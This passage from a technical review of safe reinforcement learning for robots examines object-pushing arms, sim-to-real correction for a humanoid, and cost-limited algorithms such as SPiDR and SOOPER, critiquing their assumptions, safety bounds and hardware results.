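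In the tabletop task, the arm has to cross a table crowded with objects that look alike but differ in weight and balance, without tilting any of them more than 18°. Each object has its own Gaussian process, which predicts safety from the position of the arm's tip relative to that object, so measurements remain useful after the object has moved. A position is safe for the arm only if it is safe for every object.

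The safety value is the tilt in degrees plus a closeness term that rises to 5 at contact, and the threshold is 23. Tilt alone would be zero until the arm touched the object, giving the Gaussian process no gradual change to learn from. But the closeness term is the same for a stable can and an unstable one, so the robot can learn how stable an object is only by pushing it.

The planner treats the arm as if it moved through "free space", and the safety function accounts for how the objects respond. SafeMDP similarly treated Mars as flat. The method assumes that the arm is strong enough to move every object, that the table is uniform and that objects do not affect each other's safety. A return guarantee would be hard to keep here even on a grid, because a can the arm has pushed aside may block its way back.

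Shinde and colleagues simulated a UR5, a common industrial arm, pushing cylinders that were 20 cm tall and weighed between 0.25 and 5 kg. The arm moved in 1 cm steps at a height of 15 cm and could not go around the objects. If a cylinder pivots on its far edge without sliding, it reaches the 18° tilt limit after the arm pushes it about 4.4 cm, so the robot gets only about four measurements before it exceeds the limit.

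The percentages they report for 55 trials across 11 layouts correspond to these counts:

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE, adapted to objects | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, assumed variance 0.000175 | 45 | 2 | 8 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, assumed variance 0.0002 | 42 | 0 | 13 |

Allowing for random results clearly helped. Shinde and colleagues also conclude that assuming more noise improves safety. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, with two violations under the lower variance and none under the higher. Given two violations, both would fall under the lower variance about a quarter of the time even if the two settings were equally safe.

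They then tried the method on a real Franka Emika Panda arm with a spatula attached. The objects were Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam, and a camera tracked their tilt. The arm crossed the table safely in two scenes, one with widely spaced cans and one with the cans closer together. The comparison method headed straight for the goal and knocked cans over, but it was a weaker baseline than the one in the simulations. The paper gives no count of repeated runs, so the hardware tests show that the method can work on a real arm, but not how often it fails.

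Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can get stuck, that the method can't properly handle objects that knock into each other, and that its settings depend on prior knowledge of the system. Computing time is also a limitation. It grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many would take about a thousand times as long.

### Where the distribution comes from for an untouched object

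The paper's introduction describes an environment whose "dynamics and safety characteristics are not fully known", but its problem statement assumes a "known probability distribution" over next states. In the tabletop task, the robot is supposed to have no prior knowledge of how it interacts with each object, yet the algorithm needs a distribution over next states.

Shinde and colleagues chose the variance, 0.000175, by hand, not from measurements of the objects. If it is in square metres, to match the other distances, the standard deviation is 1.3 cm, which is more than the arm's 1 cm step and far too large to describe an arm's free motion. The variance works as a safety margin, because the planner accepts a position only if the surrounding few centimetres also look safe.

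They argue that the noise level need not be accurate, because a cautious choice can keep the robot safe, though it will perform somewhat worse. This is reasonable for a rover that drifts at random, but an object's weight and balance do not change from one push to the next. If a box's hidden weight makes it swing into the robot's only way back, repeating the push will not help. A model that treats the outcome of each push as independent would still predict an eventual return, the same mistake as in the gate example from the discussion of C-UCRL. The problem would become more serious if Shinde and colleagues restored the return condition for objects, as they plan to.

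Designers could base the distribution on data from other objects. In *Omnipush*, Bauza, Alet and colleagues recorded 250 pushes of each of 250 objects with different shapes and mass distributions. Such data could give a plausible range for a new object if it resembles those in the collection. But the recordings are of objects sliding on a flat surface, so they would not show which ones tip over.

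The robot could instead learn the dynamics of the object in front of it. The model in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* needed about 100 samples to beat a standard physics formula, but it applies to only one object on one surface. The objects were also flat steel plates that could not fall over, while any training push could tip over a tall can. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) reduces this kind of risk by starting with controls already known to be safe and gradually adding others.

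A robot arm can estimate an object's mass and stability from a single gentle push if it measures force as well as tilt. The force needed to tilt an object is greatest when it starts to tip and falls to zero at the toppling angle, where the object would fall over by itself. Hyland and colleagues have the arm stop and pull back once the force has dropped to a chosen fraction of its peak, so the arm does not need to know the toppling angle beforehand. If the fraction is one half, the arm stops at roughly half that angle. They report errors below about 5 per cent for mass, height of the centre of mass and toppling angle.

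The four test objects toppled at 14.7°, 15.1°, 17.5° and 24.0°. A fixed tilt limit of 18° would have let three of them fall, so the safe limit depends on the object. The method needs an estimate of the centre of mass's horizontal position, which the robot can get from earlier pushes near the base. The method failed once, when the arm tilted a flashlight until the force had dropped to a tenth of its peak and the flashlight swivelled on its round base.

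## Robots trained in a simulator that does not match the hardware

A legged robot that learned to walk by trial and error on real ground would fall thousands of times, so engineers do most of the training in a simulator. They write the reward and the cost themselves, so they know both from the start, but they do not know how differently the real robot will move. C-UCRL and SafeMDP instead assume that the transition dynamics are known and the rewards and costs are unknown.

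### A known reward and an unknown ankle

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists every term of the reward used to train the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall with 23 controlled joints. The robot has to copy human movements such as kicks and jumps. The weight is 2.1 for keeping its feet close to the target motion, −5 for exceeding a motor's torque limit, and −200 for straying so far from the target motion that the attempt has to end. The robot does not have to discover any of these terms. There is no separate cost with a limit, so only the penalties in the reward discourage damage.

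The G1's dynamics are less certain. If the simulator overestimates motor strength, the robot learns to jump in simulation but stays on the floor in reality. Conventional models also poorly describe the mechanical linkage that drives the G1's ankles.

Engineers can narrow the gap through system identification, which means adjusting the simulator's physical constants, such as masses and motor gains, until it reproduces recorded motion. Gao and colleagues object that this helps only if the error is in a constant someone thought to adjust, and that it often needs torque measurements that many robots cannot provide. Engineers can also replace part of the simulator with a model learned from data. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues did this for the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by training a neural network on recordings from the hardware.

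In domain randomisation, engineers train one policy in many simulators with different friction, masses and motor strengths, and hope that the real robot behaves like one of them. This does not correct the mismatch between simulator and hardware, and Gao and colleagues warn that such a policy can be too cautious for agile movement.

### Correcting a simulator from recorded motion

ASAP learns a correction to the robot's commands. The researchers first train a policy in the simulator, run it on the real robot and record each state s_t and command a_t. When they replay the commands in the simulator, the simulated robot ends up somewhere else. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second network, Δ, which adjusts each command so that the simulated motion matches the recording. The corrected simulator is

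s_(t+1) = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

If the real motors are weak, Δ weakens the simulated leg commands, so the simulated robot can't jump either. The researchers retrain the original policy in this corrected simulator, then run it on the real robot without Δ because the real motors are already weak.

For a controlled test, they used a second simulator, IsaacSim, in place of the real robot. They replayed its motions in the training simulator and measured how far the body parts were from their correct positions, in millimetres:

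| Length of replay | No correction | System identification | Learned error in the next state | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 19.5 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| 1 s | 80.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 |

ASAP's correction makes no difference over a quarter of a second. But small errors build up, and after one second the correction has removed more than half of the total error. The method in the fourth column, which predicts the error in the next state directly, has weaker results, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

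On the real G1, the average position error fell after retraining for both motions compared. It fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm (18 per cent) for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm (30 per cent) for a one-legged balancing move that was not in the correction's training data. Some of the remaining error has causes other than the sim-to-real gap. Policies trained and tested in the same simulator, where there is no such gap, still missed their targets by 98 to 116 mm on average over a larger set of movements.

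During data collection, the fast movements overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers collected 100 and corrected only the four ankle joints. The policy that made the recordings had no cost limit, although the robot was operating under the real dynamics for the first time.

ASAP also gives no bound on the remaining error, which a safety guarantee needs. A corrected command can only reproduce motions that some command can produce in the simulator. If a real foot slides on a wet floor but the simulated floor has full grip, there may be no joint command that makes the simulated foot slide the same way. Policies can still transfer well without an error bound, as ERNEST's did on sand.

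### A penalty where simulators disagree

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a policy that meets its cost limit the first time it runs on the real robot. It assumes that the reward and cost are the same in the simulator and on the robot, and that only the transition dynamics P differ.

Ordinary domain randomisation cannot guarantee that a robot will stay within its cost limit on the real hardware, because it limits only the average cost across simulators. Suppose a policy has a total cost of 2 on simulated floors with good grip and 8 on slippery ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is 5, which meets a limit of 5, but a robot in a building with slippery floors will incur a cost of 8.

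As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost. Let D(s,a) be the distance between the simulated and the real next state. (If the motion is random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.) Let L be the most that the policy's future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Then

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1−γ)) × average D

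where the average of D is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. This is a version of the simulation lemma that measures errors by distance, which suits robots much better. Suppose a simulator predicts that a foot will land 10.0 cm ahead, and it always lands 10.1 cm ahead. The L1 error in the transition probabilities is 2, the largest possible value, but D is only 1 mm. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1 per metre, that error adds at most 0.1 to the total cost. The bound does require future cost to vary smoothly with the state, though, and at the top of a staircase 1 mm can decide whether a robot falls.

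The algorithm can include this bound in training by adding a penalty to the cost of each step. The published penalty is 1/(1−γ) times as large as the bound requires, or 100 times in this example. That makes the policy more cautious than necessary but does not affect the safety proof.

Nobody can calculate L or D without data from the real robot, as As and colleagues acknowledge. They replace the penalty with one that simulators can supply. At each step, SPiDR sends the same command to n simulators with different physical constants and adds up the variances of the predicted state variables. The penalised cost is

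c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + λ·v(s,a)

where v is the sum of the variances and λ sets the degree of caution. A policy that keeps this cost within the limit has to avoid movements whose results depend heavily on uncertain constants. In one trajectory of a four-legged robot, v peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over. Eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit in three simulated tasks, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

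Under the safety theorem, the trained policy meets the limit on the real robot if the penalty, λ·v, is at least as large as the true one. As and colleagues show that a suitable λ exists when the mismatch is bounded, but v measures only how much the simulators differ from each other. If none of them models a flexible floor, their predictions can be identical and wrong, in which case λ·v is zero however large λ is.

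Variance also shrinks with the square of the distance between the simulators' predictions. If the real error is about as large as that distance, a λ that is just large enough where the predictions differ by 10 cm is ten times too small where they differ by 1 cm.

SPiDR can still work when the simulators leave something out. In one simulated race-car task, the training simulator lacked effects that the test simulator included, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. A possible reason is that uncertain constants matter most in fast driving, where missing effects also do the most harm, so the penalty would guard against both by slowing the car down.

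### Handing control back to a cautious policy

SPiDR does not update its policy after training in the simulator. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, keeps learning on the real robot and uses a cautious prior policy for safety. The prior must meet the cost limit under every model in the initial model set. It serves the same purpose as the baseline in the tabular algorithms for unknown P, but it can take over at any step, whereas the baseline runs for whole episodes. In the simulated tests with mismatched dynamics, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior with SPiDR.

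SOOPER learns a model of the motion from the robot's data. In practice this is an ensemble of neural networks, whose average prediction is the nominal model and whose spread, σ(s,a), is the uncertainty. For each proposed action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior from then on:

Q(s,a) = expected sum of γᵗ·(c(s_t,a_t) + λ·‖σ(s_t,a_t)‖)

The algorithm takes the expectation under the nominal model and uses the penalty λ·‖σ‖ to cover that model's error, so it does not have to search the model set for the worst case.

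Let C_t be the discounted cost so far in the episode and d the limit. At each step:

- if C_t + γᵗ·Q(s_t,a_t) < d, the robot takes the new policy's action;
- otherwise, it takes the prior's action.

In an invented example, a car has to get past a tyre. The cost limit is 1 and there is no discounting. The predicted cost below includes the cost of following the prior after the proposed action.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy in control |
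|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the tyre | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | New |
| Pass close to the tyre | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.10 | Prior |
| The same pass in a later episode | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | New |

The first action passes the test and its actual cost is 0.15, which brings the cost so far to 0.45. The second fails because of the uncertainty penalty. Without the penalty, its total would be 0.70, and the car would drive close to the tyre, relying on a model with little data from there. Once the car has collected more data, the penalty is smaller and the same action passes.

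The new policy trains on imagined episodes in the learned model. Each episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would get from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the handover only where it can do better than the prior. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, which helps it find better routes.

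### How far the safety theorem reaches

SOOPER's safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit. The noise in the motion must be Gaussian, and λ must be

λ = C̄·(γ/(1−γ))·(1 + √n)·β/σ_w

Here n is the number of state variables, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, β sets the width of the model set, and C̄ is at least the largest cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, n = 7, β = 2, σ_w = 0.1 and C̄ = 1, λ is about 7,200. A model uncertainty of 0.0001 would then add 0.72 to the cost of a step, when the largest real cost is 1, so the prior would almost always be in control. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, and in a simulated task they found that larger values made the robot stay within the limit more reliably.

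The switching rule also appears to guarantee less than the theorem states. It compares the limit with the cost so far plus the expected future cost, so a robot that has been lucky can use its budget again. Suppose the limit is 1 and the model is perfect. A first shortcut leads, with equal probability, to a place where the prior has no further cost or to one where even the prior incurs a cost of 1.8. The expected cost is 0.9, so the robot may take it. If it is lucky, its cost so far is still zero, and it may take a second shortcut with an expected cost of 0.9. The expected cost of the whole episode is then

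0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35

which is over the limit, although the robot followed the rule at every step.

The total cannot exceed the limit in this way if the start is fixed and the motion is deterministic, and the excess is small if noise has little effect on future cost. A stricter rule would require the total to stay below the limit after every likely outcome, not just on average.

### Requiring every sampled model to be safe

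Vignola and colleagues use no uncertainty penalty. They limit a policy's expected cost, J_c, under each of their M sampled models:

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

Suppose the limit is 15, Δ is zero, and five models predict costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30 for the same policy. The mean is 13, so a method that limits only the average would accept the policy. This algorithm rejects it because one plausible model predicts a cost of 30. As the robot collects data, the algorithm moves the sampled models into the range that the data still allows, so a model this pessimistic remains only if the data has not ruled it out.

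The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every accepted policy meets the limit under the true dynamics. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the margin Δ covers the remaining error:

Δ = ζ·√n·T²·C_max/σ_w

T is the number of steps in an episode and C_max is the largest cost of one step. With n = 7, T = 100, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, ζ must be less than 0.000004 to keep Δ below 1.

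To have such a close model among the samples, the algorithm needs at least

M = log δ / log(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

of them. B limits how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ were zero, n = 7, B = 2 and δ = 0.05 would give about 3.6 million samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their simulations with Gaussian processes and five neural networks on the real robot. They describe the theoretical number as a conservative worst case, and say that the neural-network version does not inherit the theorems.

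The algorithm also treats exploration as a constraint, requiring each policy to visit enough uncertain states. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, the robot stops exploring.

### Tests on real robots

All three algorithms that limit cost have run on hardware:

| Algorithm | Robot | Tests | Cost limit | Reward | Comparison |
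|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Race car | 5 trials per policy | Met | Higher than the comparison | Domain randomisation, which broke the limit |
| SPiDR | Unitree Go1, four legs | 10 trials per policy | Met | Similar loss on leaving the simulator | Domain randomisation, which broke the limit |
| SOOPER | Race car | 5 training runs | Met throughout | About twice the prior's | The prior policy |
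| Sampling-based | Race car | 3 training runs of 75 episodes | Met throughout | Higher than the prior's | A version that limits only the mean estimate, with higher costs |

The race cars are small and remote-controlled. In the SOOPER and sampling-based tests, the car receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind tyres. The cost includes the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 in the sampling-based test allows light contact with the tyres. A violation in these tests is therefore a hard bump, which a car can usually withstand.

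The SPiDR tests are the clearest evidence that a simulated cost can be misleading. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots. On the race car they also earned less reward, because they often overshot the target. The pattern was the same when As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm.

SPiDR also did much better on the Go1 than RAMU, an earlier method designed for uncertain dynamics. RAMU's policies followed their commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's never fell. But RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference. If As and colleagues tested five trained policies ten times each, SPiDR completed 50 trials without a fall. Even if those trials were independent, the true fall rate could be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent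 confidence.

SOOPER's results show that a robot can improve on its prior while staying within the limit. Wendl and colleagues ran the competing methods only in simulation, so they did not compare SOOPER with other algorithms on hardware. In a second hardware test, they trained the prior on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car instead of in a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on the prior and stayed within the limit.

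In the sampling-based test, both versions started with the same model and 25,000 recorded transitions, and differed only in whether the limit applied to each model or to their average. The averaging version had higher costs, which suggests that checking each model separately helps, though three training runs are few. A policy already known to be safe generated these transitions, so the experiment began with some of the knowledge that safe learning needs.

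### Whether the new assumptions are easier to justify

SPiDR requires a bounded sim-to-real gap and a future cost that varies smoothly with the state, instead of known transition dynamics. The proofs for SOOPER and the sampling-based algorithm assume smooth dynamics with known constants, a calibrated model set (one that contains the true dynamics with high probability), and a prior policy that is safe under every model in the initial set.

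Assuming a bounded gap is easier to justify than assuming an exact P, because an exact P is the special case in which the gap is zero. Engineers can also test the bound by comparing predictions with recorded motion, as they can with the disturbance bound of a quadrotor. As and colleagues argue that the gap is finite, since policies trained in current simulators already work on several kinds of robot without further training. This is a reasonable argument that a bound exists, but it does not establish the bound's value.

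Recorded data can support a bound only for the states the robot has visited. Suppose all 25,000 recorded transitions stay inside a proposed bound. If they were independent, the share of transitions outside it could still be as high as about one in 8,300, at 95 per cent confidence. At 60 commands a second, that is one every 2.3 minutes of driving. Successive transitions are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this. A new policy will also visit other states, and the broken G1 robots show that collecting data on extreme movements can damage the hardware.

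Known smoothness is harder to justify, particularly for collisions. A car driving at 2 m/s and receiving 60 commands a second travels 33 mm between commands. If it starts 34 mm from a rigid wall, it is still moving at 2 m/s when the next command arrives, but if it starts 32 mm away, it has already hit the wall and stopped. A 2 mm difference in position changes the next velocity by 2 m/s, so the smoothness constant must be at least 1,000 m/s per metre. With that constant, a measurement taken 1 cm away limits the predicted velocity only to within 10 m/s, which is too loose to be useful. Tyres are softer than walls, so the change is less abrupt, but the model is still least smooth in collisions, where the car incurs its costs.

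Vignola and colleagues defend such assumptions by arguing that nobody can certify a policy as safe unless the unknown dynamics have some structure. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly assume that the unknown transition probabilities belong to a known function space, "for mathematical consistency". They use a barrier function to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The function is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, so the probability over T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.01, c = 0.0001, T = 500 and ν = 1, the bound is 6 per cent. The average rise depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so they estimate it from data, and the estimate is reliable only if the assumption about the function space holds.

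Designers can calibrate a model set by checking how often new measurements fall inside the predicted range and widening the range if too many fall outside. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread of their neural networks was a reliable guide in practice. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as SPiDR's simulators can. Neither the proofs nor the hardware tests rule this out for a surface the robot has not yet driven on.

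Safe priors are harder to find for some robots than for others. A wheeled robot on level ground can usually brake. In one of Wendl and colleagues' simulated tasks, a hand-written braking policy kept the robot within its limit, though the robot learned more slowly than with a trained prior. A humanoid in mid-jump has no equivalent, because switching off its motors makes it fall. Gao and colleagues used a separate walking policy to keep the G1 balanced between movements, but they had trained that policy in simulation too. To use it as a safe prior, they would have to show that it keeps the robot upright under every plausible model, even when it takes over from an awkward position mid-movement.
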